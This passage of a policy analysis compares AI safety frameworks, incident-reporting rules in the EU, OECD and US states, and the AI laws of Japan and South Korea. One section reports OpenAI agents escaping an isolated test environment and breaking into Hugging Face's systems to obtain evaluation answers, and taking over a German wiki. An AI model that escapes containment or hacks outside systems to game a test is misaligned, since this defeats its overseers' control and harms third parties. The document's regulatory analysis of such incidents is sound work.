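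The effect of this omission was apparent in April 2026, when Anthropic decided not to release its model Mythos publicly because it could find software vulnerabilities, and offered it only to vetted organisations. CSIS regards this decision as consistent with the Seoul pledge, but says that no authority could have compelled it and that another company might have decided differently. The claim about authorities is slightly overstated, since on 12 June the US federal government used export controls to block access to Mythos and another Anthropic model for people who were not US citizens. But that was a national security measure, unrelated to whether Anthropic had kept to its framework.

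The Seoul promise of publication allowed companies to withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or if it would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". In California, a developer must post its framework "clearly and conspicuously" on its website. It may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. The statute does not require developers to weigh trade secrets against public benefit, so the voluntary promise went further than the law on this one point.

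In the EU, signatories must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their safety framework within five business days of confirming it. But according to METR, they have to publish only a summary, and only as far as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

On accountability, the companies promised at Seoul to assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources", and to explain how outsiders were involved, "if at all". The EU Code also requires signatories to allocate responsibility for systemic risk. SB 53 requires a description of internal governance practices and of the use of third parties, but does not require a named person to be in charge. The original RAISE Act required senior compliance staff, but New York removed that requirement as well. Illinois has partly restored the idea by requiring outside auditors to examine whether a developer has designated and empowered senior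 people to run its controls.

Breaking a promise made at Seoul carries no legal penalty. CSIS cites a tracker run by Project Midas, which gave Anthropic a B– for keeping the commitments and other leading developers a C or worse. In California, the attorney general can now seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". New York and Illinois both set the maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Cooley notes that New York's maximums are a tenth of those in the state's original Act.

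EU fines can be far larger, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. They apply to breaches of the AI Act, not of the Code, but a signatory that ignores its own framework loses its easiest way to show that it complies with the Act.

### How California's wording reached New York and Illinois

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, in September 2024. He then commissioned an expert report on frontier AI policy, and a year later he signed SB 53, a much lighter bill. In his signing statement he called the law a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

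New York followed California's law very closely. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The law firm Cooley describes the new framework requirements as "copied" from California and the definition of a frontier model as "lifted nearly verbatim". The amended act also uses California's term for the required document, "frontier AI framework", instead of New York's original "safety and security protocol".

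The borrowing is clearest in the legislative findings, where a legislature explains why it is acting. The California legislature wrote that the state "is leading the world in artificial intelligence innovation and research". The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeats the sentence with New York in place of California. New York's list of benefits from AI also includes "wildfire forecasting and prevention", a more natural priority for California.

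Illinois drew on the laws of both California and New York. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* was signed on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). It requires a framework to cover the same ten subjects, in California's order. As in California, a developer must describe how it "approaches" each subject, where the New York law says "handles". Illinois also requires developers to file a disclosure statement with the state before operating a frontier model, a requirement found in the New York law but not in California's SB 53. The Illinois audit resembles the one in New York's original RAISE Act, so Illinois may have adopted a provision that New York had dropped. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) says that all three states use "the same core regulatory template".

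The evidence that California borrowed from Seoul is much weaker. SB 53 does not mention the Seoul commitments or use any of their more distinctive terms, such as "intolerable" risks or "home governments". Both texts refer to "unreleased model weights", but so do the White House commitments of 2023. The California legislature instead named company practice as the origin, finding that the major developers had "already voluntarily established the creation, use, and publication of frontier AI frameworks". That practice is therefore the most likely common source of the Seoul pledge and the California law. The pledge could still have influenced the law indirectly, since some of its 20 signatories may have published frameworks only because they had promised to at Seoul.

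### What CSIS found in nine frameworks

CSIS compared the obligations in nine texts as of June 2026. Six are state bills. SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 are now law, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and Michigan's H.B. 4668 and Massachusetts's S. 2630 had not passed by then. The other three texts are the safety chapter of the EU Code, the Seoul commitments, and a transparency framework that Anthropic proposed to legislators. CSIS chose Anthropic's proposal over other company documents because Anthropic wrote it to inform the main debates on the state bills and published it during them.

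CSIS found four duties in all nine:

- to put a safety framework into practice;
- to assess the risks that a model might pose;
- to take measures to reduce those risks;
- to publish the framework, in redacted or summarised form if necessary.

All the texts except Anthropic's proposal also require security measures, such as protecting model weights. CSIS finds this omission surprising, given how valuable the weights are to developers.

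The finding describes the texts accurately, but the nine texts are not all independent decisions. SB 53, the final RAISE Act, SB 315 and the Massachusetts bill follow much the same template, so their agreement mostly shows that legislators copied California. The duty to publish also varies more than the list suggests, because under the EU Code the public may see only a summary. CSIS also gets a few details wrong. For example, it says SB 53 applies from January 2027, but the law has applied since January 2026.

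Requirements for outside checks were the least stable of the common proposals. California's legislators added compulsory third-party audits to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed them before the final vote. New York's original RAISE Act also required audits, but the state dropped them after what CSIS calls fierce opposition. Both states now only require developers to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators. Illinois kept its audit requirement, and the Michigan bill includes one too. The final EU Code requires external evaluation of a model unless the model is similar to one already considered safe enough or the company can't find suitable experts. Yoshua Bengio insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework", while industry argued that even with these exceptions the requirement went beyond the AI Act.

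CSIS discusses all of these together, but an audit in Illinois is quite different from an external evaluation in the EU. An EU evaluator tests the model, while METR explains that an Illinois auditor checks whether the company wrote, published and followed its framework, "but not whether the models are safe". A company with an undemanding framework could pass every year.

The Illinois rules try to keep the auditor independent. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have access to the unredacted documents. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. But the attorney general also has access only to a redacted version, so the official who would bring a case may not see everything the auditor wrote.

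SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down a model and all its copies if risks passed certain levels. CSIS found no such provision in the newer bills from California, Illinois, Michigan and New York, and reports that EU legislators never considered one. There was also no agreement on banning the deployment of high-risk models. CSIS attributes this partly to industry opposition, and suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect": once California had passed a version that companies could accept, other states moved quickly towards it.

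### Whether the laws only ratify what companies already did

This history supports the objection that lawmakers enacted only duties the leading companies had already accepted, while the duties that would have constrained them most were dropped. CSIS observes that heavier bills failed while those that "mirror industrial practice" became law. In their findings, the California and New York legislatures call frameworks an existing "industry best practice". Company policies and the EU Code were also similar enough for METR (2025) to combine them in a model framework for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the Code and secondarily on the common elements of company policies.

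Companies' existing safety practices were not very good. CSIS cites a 2025 index from the Future of Life Institute, in which only three of seven companies reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. It also cites ratings by SaferAI, in which the best company scored 34% for risk management maturity. A law that requires companies to continue these practices would set a low standard.

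A company can now be fined for failing to follow its own safety framework. For example, a developer's framework might rule out releasing a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen unless outside testers have tried and failed to defeat its safeguards. If the testers succeeded and the company released the model anyway, it would face criticism if it had only signed the Seoul commitments. In California, the attorney general could sue it for failing to follow its framework and seek another penalty if it falsely claimed to have followed it. From 2028, an Illinois auditor would have to describe the lapse in a report.

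The laws also apply to companies that never made a pledge. Signing at Seoul was voluntary, but California's law binds any developer that meets its tests for computing power and revenue. The California legislature found that not all developers were reporting in a way that was "consistent and sufficient" to protect the public.

The reply is correct but incomplete, because the penalty is small for the companies concerned. California requires safety frameworks only from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum fine for one violation is always less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Even if a court found ten violations, the fines would total less than 2%.

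SB 53 also creates a perverse incentive to be vague. It leaves the content mostly to the developer, and careful lawyers will tend to advise vagueness because precise promises are easier to break and to prove broken. New York's requirement to describe each subject "in detail" discourages this, and Cooley notes that the responsible office there can also make further rules. California's law gives its agency no similar general power.

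The company can also avoid a breach by changing its framework first. Under SB 53, a developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but no official has to accept the justification. In the example above, the company could have deleted the rule about outside testers and then released the model legally. The EU Code makes this harder, because an updated framework must still be at least "state-of-the-art" and the AI Office receives every new version. The American laws therefore protect fairly well against a sudden breach, but only weakly against a company that openly loosens its framework over time.

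### The White House Accord and the bills in Congress

The Trump administration has opposed state regulation of AI. In December 2025 it created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 it asked Congress to override them. But CSIS reports that after Mythos the White House also briefly considered requiring a review of the most capable models before release. The order the president issued in June made the review voluntary.

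On 29 September 2026 President Trump and AI company executives agreed on voluntary safety standards (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed this White House Accord. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* calls the text the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and describes it as a four-point plan. The plan combines controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight (Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

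The accord now has deadlines for the six companies, which are to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, with control standards and board reviews to follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) adds that the companies must form internal safety teams by the end of December, and gives 31 January 2027 as the date for minimum standards for internal controls.

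If the companies meet these dates, they will have outside auditors a year before Illinois requires them. The accord therefore includes the kind of check that California and New York removed from their bills. But because the accord is only "morally binding", a company that misses a deadline faces no fine, as with the Seoul pledge. Much also depends on what the auditors examine, since an audit against standards that the companies largely wrote would be little stricter than the audit Illinois requires.

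Congress has come closer to the states' approach. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. CSIS found that the draft's provisions on frontier AI had the same core elements as the state bills. It also borrowed a model of independent verification organisations from Virginia and Connecticut. In return, the draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years.

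By early December there were three major proposals, all stronger than that draft in at least one respect. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
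- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before the release of an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm others.

None of the three federal proposals is law, and members will have to reintroduce any that do not pass before the new Congress starts in January. Their most significant difference from the state laws is the power to block a model. At Seoul, the companies promised to hold back a model that remained too dangerous, but the state laws omit that promise. The federal proposals would bring it back in another form, with the government rather than the developer deciding.

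The American texts share only part of their vocabulary. The most consistent term is "frontier", which appears in the state laws' "frontier AI framework", the title of the accord's joint commitment and the name of Trahan's bill, although the White House officially prefers "Super Intelligence". The terms for risk vary more: the Seoul companies wrote of "severe" risks, the EU of "systemic" ones and the three state legislatures of "catastrophic" ones. Accounts of the accord mainly use the terms "robust internal controls", audits and board oversight, which are closer to corporate accounting rules than to the thresholds and mitigations of Seoul. A developer could satisfy all of these texts with one set of tests, but would have to describe the results in at least three ways.

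## Incident reports and company disclosures

A safety framework sets out a developer's plans in advance, while an incident report informs an authority after something has gone wrong. The OECD has worked on a shared vocabulary for incident reports since 2022. Lawmakers have used only part of it, and the OECD took one important definition from the draft EU AI Act.

### The OECD's incidents and hazards

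*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) separates events that caused harm from events that might have. An *AI incident* is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. An *AI hazard* is an event that "could plausibly lead" to an incident, and near misses count as hazards. A *serious AI incident* causes more severe harm, such as a death or an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. An *AI disaster* is more severe still and may exceed a community's capacity to cope. The OECD leaves each country to decide how bad an event must be to count as serious.

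The OECD acknowledges that its definition of "serious incident" came from the proposed AI Act. According to Perset and Aranda, it "aligns with" the proposal's definition, which they reprint in an annex. A European Commission official was also one of the four chairs of the OECD's expert group. The wording supports this. In the draft that the European Parliament adopted in March 2024, the disruption had to affect the "management and operation" of critical infrastructure. The OECD text also has "and", while the final Act has "management or operation".

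This is much better evidence that a forum borrowed from a law than the phrase "infers how to" in the definition of an AI system, because the OECD has not named its source for that phrase.

| | OECD serious AI incident | AI Act, Article 3(49) | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Death or serious harm to health | Same | Death or bodily injury from loss of control or from unauthorised access to model weights |
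| Critical infrastructure | Serious and irreversible disruption | Same | No separate category |
| Rights | Serious violations, including of labour and intellectual property rights | Infringement of EU law that protects fundamental rights | Not covered |
| Property and environment | Serious harm, including to "communities" | Serious harm, but no mention of communities | Damage above $1 billion from a catastrophic risk |
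| Potential harm | A separate category, the serious hazard | Not covered | Only if a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a much higher catastrophic risk |

California's definition of a *critical safety incident* has almost nothing in common with the OECD's wording. It covers four kinds of event, all specific to frontier models. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that three of the four require actual harm. New York and Illinois use the same definition as California.

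None of these laws makes the OECD's "hazard" a category that companies must report. The EU's Code of Practice comes closest, because signatories use information about near misses when they assess risks. But "near miss" is an ordinary term in safety engineering, so its use is not evidence that the drafters took the idea from the OECD. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), there was still no consensus definition of an AI incident by July 2025, more than a year after the OECD published its own.

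### A common form without a deadline

The OECD's next step was a standard form. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, collected 88 possible criteria from four existing sources, including a database of AI incidents and a portal for product recalls. They kept 29, of which seven are mandatory:

- a title;
- a description of the incident;
- the AI system's connection with it;
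- information about the person reporting it;
- supporting material;
- severity, on a scale from hazard to disaster;
- the type of harm.

The form doesn't require the date, the country, or the names of the system and its developer. This makes sense because anyone can fill it in, including a victim who doesn't know which company built the system, but a regulator investigating a developer would need those details.

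The framework is meant to complement national reporting systems and sets no deadlines. The deadlines in the table come from the EU Code and the state laws.

| Rule | Event | First report due | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days | AI Office |
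| EU Code | Death | 10 days | AI Office |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days | AI Office |
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
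| All three states | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |

In the EU, signatories to the Code must also inform national authorities where applicable. The reporting period starts when the company learns or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. The company must then update its report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days after that. According to Arnold and Llerena, the state laws require little more than the date and a brief summary.

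The Code's reporting periods of 2, 10 and 15 days match those for high-risk systems in Article 73 of the AI Act. The Code's five-day period for cybersecurity breaches has no counterpart in Article 73.

### What the Commission took from the OECD

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains the reporting duty for high-risk systems and "seeks to align with the OECD framework wherever possible". A footnote quotes the OECD's definitions of an incident and a serious incident in full. The Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), the page that opened the public consultation, also mentions the OECD's framework and its AI Incidents Monitor, which tracks incidents reported in the news.

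The draft takes very little from the OECD in substance. The Act defines a "serious incident" but not an "incident", and the Commission refers to the OECD when it explains the undefined term. But the Commission's own examples include misclassifications and temporary downtime, which may harm nobody, in which case they would not be incidents under the OECD's definition.

Most of the detail comes from other EU law. For instance, the list of serious harms to health draws on EU guidance for medical devices, and the explanations of critical infrastructure and environmental damage rely on EU directives.

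Both texts include violations of rights, but the OECD requires a violation to be serious, while Article 3(49) covers any infringement of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The Commission reads this part of the Act narrowly and treats only large-scale infringements that significantly interfere with rights as reportable, which brings the Act closer to the OECD's version. The Commission probably did not borrow this reading from the OECD, since it relies on the purpose of Article 73 and does not cite the OECD on this point.

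The guidance also leaves out general-purpose models, for which the Commission refers developers to the Code and to separate guidelines. The Commission published another reporting template on 4 November 2025, with fields that follow the Code's list of required information, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

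### The Hiroshima reports

The OECD also runs a reporting system for the G7's Hiroshima code, which covers companies' general practices rather than particular events. The OECD describes the system as voluntary and expects it to make companies' measures against risk more transparent and easier to compare.

Companies answer questions in seven parts: risk evaluation, risk management and information security, transparency about their systems, governance and incident management, the marking of AI-generated content, safety research, and benefits to society. They explain how they record incidents and share information with others, but they can complete the report without listing any incidents.

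The first round of 20 reports came out in April 2025. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI took part, as did several large Japanese companies, including Fujitsu, NEC and NTT. CAIDP later counted 25 reports, which suggests slow growth.

The OECD reviewed the first 20 reports in September 2025. It found that companies evaluated risks in quite different ways, and that mainly the largest technology companies had tools for marking AI-generated content. The review relied on what the companies wrote about themselves, so it is better evidence of their stated policies than of how well those policies work.

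Neither the EU nor the three American states accept a Hiroshima report as compliance with their incident rules. California accepts a substitute for its own incident reports only under a federal law, regulation or guidance document that its Office of Emergency Services has designated. The OECD's incident form and the Hiroshima reports are not yet fully aligned, and Perset and colleagues list the connection between them as a subject for further work.

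### A theft of model weights

Suppose a hacker copies the weights of a frontier model on 1 March 2027, and the developer discovers the theft the same day. The hacker hasn't used the weights, and nobody has been hurt. The developer has signed the EU Code and is large enough that all the duties in the three state laws apply to it.

If a hacker steals the weights of a company's AI model, the theft is probably a hazard under the OECD's definitions, because someone could plausibly use the weights to cause harm later. It would be a serious hazard if the model could help to make a biological weapon, for example. The OECD counts the company's financial loss as harm to property, but the theft is an incident only if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system led to that harm. This would be the case if the hacker used an AI agent for the break-in or the model copied itself out. The OECD doesn't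 require anyone to report hazards or incidents.

In the EU, the developer should report the theft to the AI Office by 6 March. The Code lists the exfiltration of model weights as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach, and its definition of exfiltration includes access by any "unauthorised actor".

A company reluctant to report the theft of its model weights could argue that the theft is not a serious incident. The Code's deadlines apply to serious incidents, and the Act's definition of that term prevails over the Code. To meet the definition, in Article 3(49), a theft that hurts nobody would most likely have to count as serious harm to property. The Commission's draft guidance for high-risk systems treats damage to property as serious if the owner can no longer use it for its intended purpose, but a company can still use its weights after someone steals a copy.

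That guidance doesn't apply to general-purpose models, and a signatory that relied on it would be ignoring the Code's plain words. A developer that had not signed the Code would have a stronger case for relying on it, because Article 55 requires it to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but sets no fixed number of days. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) note that only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act.

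California requires a report of unauthorised access to model weights only if the access results in death or bodily injury. Even if the weights are worth more than $1 billion, the access alone is not a catastrophic risk, because such a risk must involve certain acts by the model itself, such as an autonomous cyberattack. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so the access alone does not start their shorter deadline of 72 hours.

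| | Classification | Who must be told | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Hazard, possibly serious | Nobody | None |
| EU, signatory to the Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | AI Office, and national authorities where applicable | 6 March 2027 |
| EU, non-signatory | Disputable | AI Office, if the incident is serious | "Without undue delay" |
| California, New York and Illinois | Not a critical safety incident | Nobody under these laws | None |

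If someone later used the weights to injure a person, the developer would have to report it in all three states, but by then the authorities would have lost the chance to prepare. Arnold and Llerena argue that model thefts and losses of control should be reportable even when they cause no harm.

The usual objection is that authorities would receive more reports than they could handle. The Commission similarly says that, for high-risk systems, a focus on serious incidents has an "important filtering function". That is a good reason not to report every misclassified photograph, but a weak reason to exempt the theft of a frontier model, since only a few companies have such models and a short notice would take them very little effort.

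### OpenAI's reports in 2026

A case in July 2026 tested the definitions. During an internal evaluation of hacking skills, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated computing environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to the evaluation. Nobody was injured.

Arnold and Llerena conclude that the American state laws arguably did not require a report. Only the category for deceptive models could apply, and it would require that the agents had deceived OpenAI to subvert its controls, outside a test designed to draw out that behaviour, and in a way that showed "materially increased catastrophic risk". The last condition is the hardest to meet. A company may also have to investigate before it can tell whether its model deceived it, although reports are partly meant to start such investigations.

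OpenAI informed the EU's AI Office of the incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the incident was reportable under the AI Act, but that similar incidents in future may not be.

OpenAI also filed a report with the Commission about a German wiki that its agents had taken over. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this in September without saying which provision the report came under. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the event met the Act's definition, because nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running and there was no obvious serious damage to property. This is one commentator's reading, not a ruling, and Hennis writes for a firm that sells compliance training. OpenAI may have reported the event anyway because the Code makes reporting less risky by stating that a report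 "is not an admission of wrongdoing".

The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent incidents, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It wants to know how many there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies have changed in response.

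## Japan, South Korea and the Council of Europe treaty

Japan led the G7's Hiroshima Process and South Korea co-hosted the Seoul summit, so their laws are a fair test of whether governments enact what they promote internationally. Japan passed its AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Both laws have some connection to the OECD, G7 and summit texts, but much of their wording is domestic. The Council of Europe's AI convention is much closer to those texts, though it is not yet in force.

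The table compares the Japanese and Korean definitions, and two from a Brazilian bill, with the OECD's. The wording is translated, so small differences mean less than they would between two English texts. The table leaves out the convention, which repeats the OECD's 2023 definition almost exactly.

| Text | What it defines | Objectives | Does it "infer"? | Outputs | Environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
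| OECD, 2019 | AI system | Human-defined | No mention | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Real or virtual |
| OECD, 2023 | AI system | Explicit or implicit | Yes | Predictions, content, recommendations, decisions | Physical or virtual |
| Japan, 2025 | AI-related technology | No mention | Inference is a human ability that the technology replaces | "Results" | No mention |
| South Korea, 2024 | AI system | A given objective | Yes | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Real and virtual |
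| Brazil, bill of May 2023 | AI system | A given set | Yes | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Virtual or real |
| Brazil, Senate text of December 2024 | AI system | Explicit or implicit | Yes | Prediction, content, recommendation, decision | Virtual, physical or real |

### Japan's law and its guidelines

Japan was working on AI principles before the OECD formed its expert group. In 2016 it proposed common principles for AI development to the other G7 technology ministers, and its communications ministry published development guidelines in July 2017. The Cabinet Office followed with human-centred principles in March 2019, two months before the OECD adopted its Recommendation. *AI事業者ガイドライン(第1.0版)について* (飯野, 2024), by an economy ministry official, includes a timeline of these texts alongside the OECD and Hiroshima ones. So when a Japanese text and an OECD text agree, the idea could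 have started in either place.

The AI Promotion Act is mostly about what the government should do. It creates an AI Strategy Headquarters and requires a national plan for AI. The Act has 28 articles, of which only Article 7 really addresses companies, according to *日本の AI 法制* (2026), a newsletter by the law firm One Asia Lawyers. Article 7 encourages businesses to use AI to become more efficient and create new industries, and it requires them to cooperate with government measures. The Act has no penalties, but according to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, the government can give guidance to a company that violates its obligations and, if necessary, publish its name.

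Article 13 links the Act to the forum texts by instructing the government to write guidelines in line with the intent of "international norms". The Act does not name those norms, but the Cabinet Office (内閣府) did in a planning note, *ＡＩ法に基づく適正性確保に関する指針の整備について*, stating that the guidelines were to refer to the Hiroshima Process documents and the OECD principles. An annex reprints the headings of all ten OECD principles and recommendations and begins a list of the Hiroshima actions. The officials responsible for the text cited the forum documents expressly, which is stronger evidence than any available for the American state laws.

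The citation shows which texts the officials consulted, but the guideline's main list probably comes from an earlier Japanese document. The Cabinet Office's official summary of the draft, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の適正性確保に関する指針（案）（概要）*, names ten elements: human-centredness, fairness, safety, transparency, accountability, security, privacy, fair competition, AI literacy and innovation. The AI Guidelines for Business, which two Japanese ministries published in April 2024, contain the same ten. Fair competition and literacy were already in the Cabinet Office's principles of March 2019, and neither is a heading in the OECD's list. So the drafters seem to have checked a Japanese list against international norms rather than derived a new one from them.

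The final guideline, 人工知能戦略本部's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の適正性確保に関する指針* (2025), dates from 19 December 2025. It is meant to encourage voluntary efforts by everyone involved with AI, including ordinary users, so it has a much wider audience than the original Hiroshima code. Companies looking for more detail turn to the Guidelines for Business. The latest version, 総務省・経済産業省's *AI事業者ガイドライン* (2026), uses the title of the Hiroshima principles for all AI actors as a section heading. The previous version headed that section "common guidelines for businesses involved with advanced AI systems", so the reference to Hiroshima is now more prominent.

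Japan's definition of AI owes little or nothing to the OECD. The Act's Japanese text, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律* (2025), defines "AI-related technology" as technology that artificially replaces the human abilities of cognition, inference and judgement, together with technology for information systems that use it to process input and output a result. The OECD defines systems rather than technology and avoids any comparison with people. A likelier source is a 2016 Japanese law on the use of public and private data, which defined "AI-related technology" as the artificial realisation of intellectual functions such as learning, inference and judgement. Japan kept this term after the OECD revised its own definition in 2023.

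### Why Japan legislated so few duties

The government's documents suggest that it wanted more AI in Japan and saw heavy regulation as an obstacle. An early outline of the bill, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（仮称）の概要* (2025), lists four principles. The first is to keep the ability to develop AI in Japan and make the industry more competitive. Transparency and proper use come third. The enacted law still aims at "enhancing international competitiveness", in the official English text from Japanese Law Translation. Japanese Law Translation's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization* gives one aim as making Japan "the friendliest country to develop and utilize AI". The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan’s AI Promotion Act* describes the law as "innovation-first".

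The fourth principle in the early outline was that Japan should cooperate internationally and take a leading role, which fits well with a light domestic law. The Hiroshima code is voluntary, so a government can follow it faithfully through voluntary guidelines. Voluntary norms are also easier for other countries to adopt, since a country can join the Hiroshima Friends Group without changing its laws. But the nature of the code alone can't explain Japan's choice. The EU put much the same material into a regulation with large fines because it wanted something different from its law.

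Japan may change the law. One Asia Lawyers report that the second national AI plan, which the cabinet approved on 14 July 2026, calls for "active and constant" review of the system, including the Act. If the government later adds duties for companies, the guidelines would be the obvious source of wording, and language from the Hiroshima texts could then enter binding Japanese law indirectly.

### South Korea's law before and after the Seoul summit

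South Korea had been drafting an AI law for years before it hosted the summit. Members of the National Assembly began introducing bills in 2020. In February 2023, a subcommittee approved a combined text that promoted the AI industry and set some rules for "high-risk" uses. That text lapsed when the Assembly's term ended on 29 May 2024, a week after the summit. The new Assembly merged 19 bills into the AI Basic Act and passed it on 26 December 2024.

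According to Digital Watch's *South Korea sets the global standard for frontier AI regulation*, the law's obligations cover high-impact AI in critical sectors, safety rules for the most capable models, and transparency for generative AI. The first of these clearly predates the summit. The safety rules came later and depend on a compute threshold, an idea that entered government texts with the American executive order of October 2023, eight months after the subcommittee's vote.

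The Act defines AI separately from an AI system, as the electronic realisation of human abilities such as learning, reasoning, perception, judgement and understanding language. This definition also has a domestic precedent in a 2020 Korean law on digital policy, which refers to technology for realising "learning, reasoning and judgement" electronically.

The definition of an AI system, by contrast, is very likely borrowed. It combines parts of both OECD versions. The "given" objective, the "real and virtual" environments and the three outputs are from 2019, while the verb "infer" and the reference to adaptiveness match the 2023 revision. "Content" is missing, although the Act has rules for generative AI. A drafter starting from scratch would be unlikely to produce this mixture, but someone updating an older Korean draft easily could. The newer elements might have come from the OECD directly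 or through the EU AI Act, and the wording doesn't show which.

The Act's definition of generative AI seems to come from the United States. It covers systems that produce text, sound, images and other outputs by imitating "the structure and characteristics" of input data. Executive Order 14110 defines generative AI as models that "emulate the structure and characteristics of input data". The phrase is unusual enough that the match is good evidence of a connection, even in translation. California used similar wording in two 2024 laws on generative AI, so the order may not have been the direct source.

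### High-impact and high-performance AI

*High-impact AI* is the Korean counterpart to the EU's high-risk systems. The term covers systems that could seriously affect life, physical safety or basic rights and that operate in listed fields, such as energy, drinking water, health care, hiring, loan decisions and school assessment. The EU's list of high-risk uses overlaps heavily with this one, and the 2023 Korean draft used the EU's term "high-risk". This is consistent with European influence but does not prove it, because any legislator asked where AI could do serious harm would probably name hospitals, power stations and banks. The OECD and Hiroshima texts contain no such list. The term that replaced "high-risk" in Korea, "high-impact", had appeared in a failed Canadian bill of 2022.

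The rules for high-performance AI apply above a compute threshold in a presidential decree.

| | South Korea | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | AI system above a set amount of compute, known as high-performance AI | General-purpose AI model with systemic risk | Frontier model |
| Training compute | At least 10^26 FLOP | More than 10^25 FLOP | More than 10^26 operations |
| Role of the number | One condition; the decree also considers how advanced and how risky the system is | Creates a presumption that developers can contest | Part of the definition |
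| Main duty | Manage risks, monitor incidents and report the results to the ministry | Assess and mitigate systemic risks | Publish and follow a safety framework |
| Maximum penalty | 30 million won (roughly $20,000) | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation |

South Korea's compute threshold matches the American one, which first appeared in Executive Order 14110. No text from the OECD, the G7 or the AI summits contains a threshold that could have been its source.

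The duty attached to the number is closer to the forums' wording. A developer has to identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the AI lifecycle, and set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents. The first two Hiroshima actions cover the same subjects in the same order, and the first includes the phrase "identify, evaluate, and mitigate risks across the AI lifecycle". South Korea isn't in the G7, but it belongs to the Friends Group, and the Seoul Declaration names the Hiroshima code. Borrowing is plausible, but the similar wording doesn't establish it, because almost any risk management manual describes the job as identifying, assessing and mitigating risks.

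Much less of the Seoul texts appears in the law. It does not require companies to set thresholds for intolerable risk, publish a safety framework or hold back a model that remains too dangerous, although companies had promised all three in a pledge that the Korean government helped to announce. The summit most likely influenced the creation of the national AI Safety Institute, since the Seoul Declaration encouraged countries to set up such institutes. Digital Watch reports that the Act creates one, but South Korea's institute had already opened in November 2024, a month before the vote. Britain and the United States had set up theirs before the summit, so South Korea could have followed their examples without the declaration.

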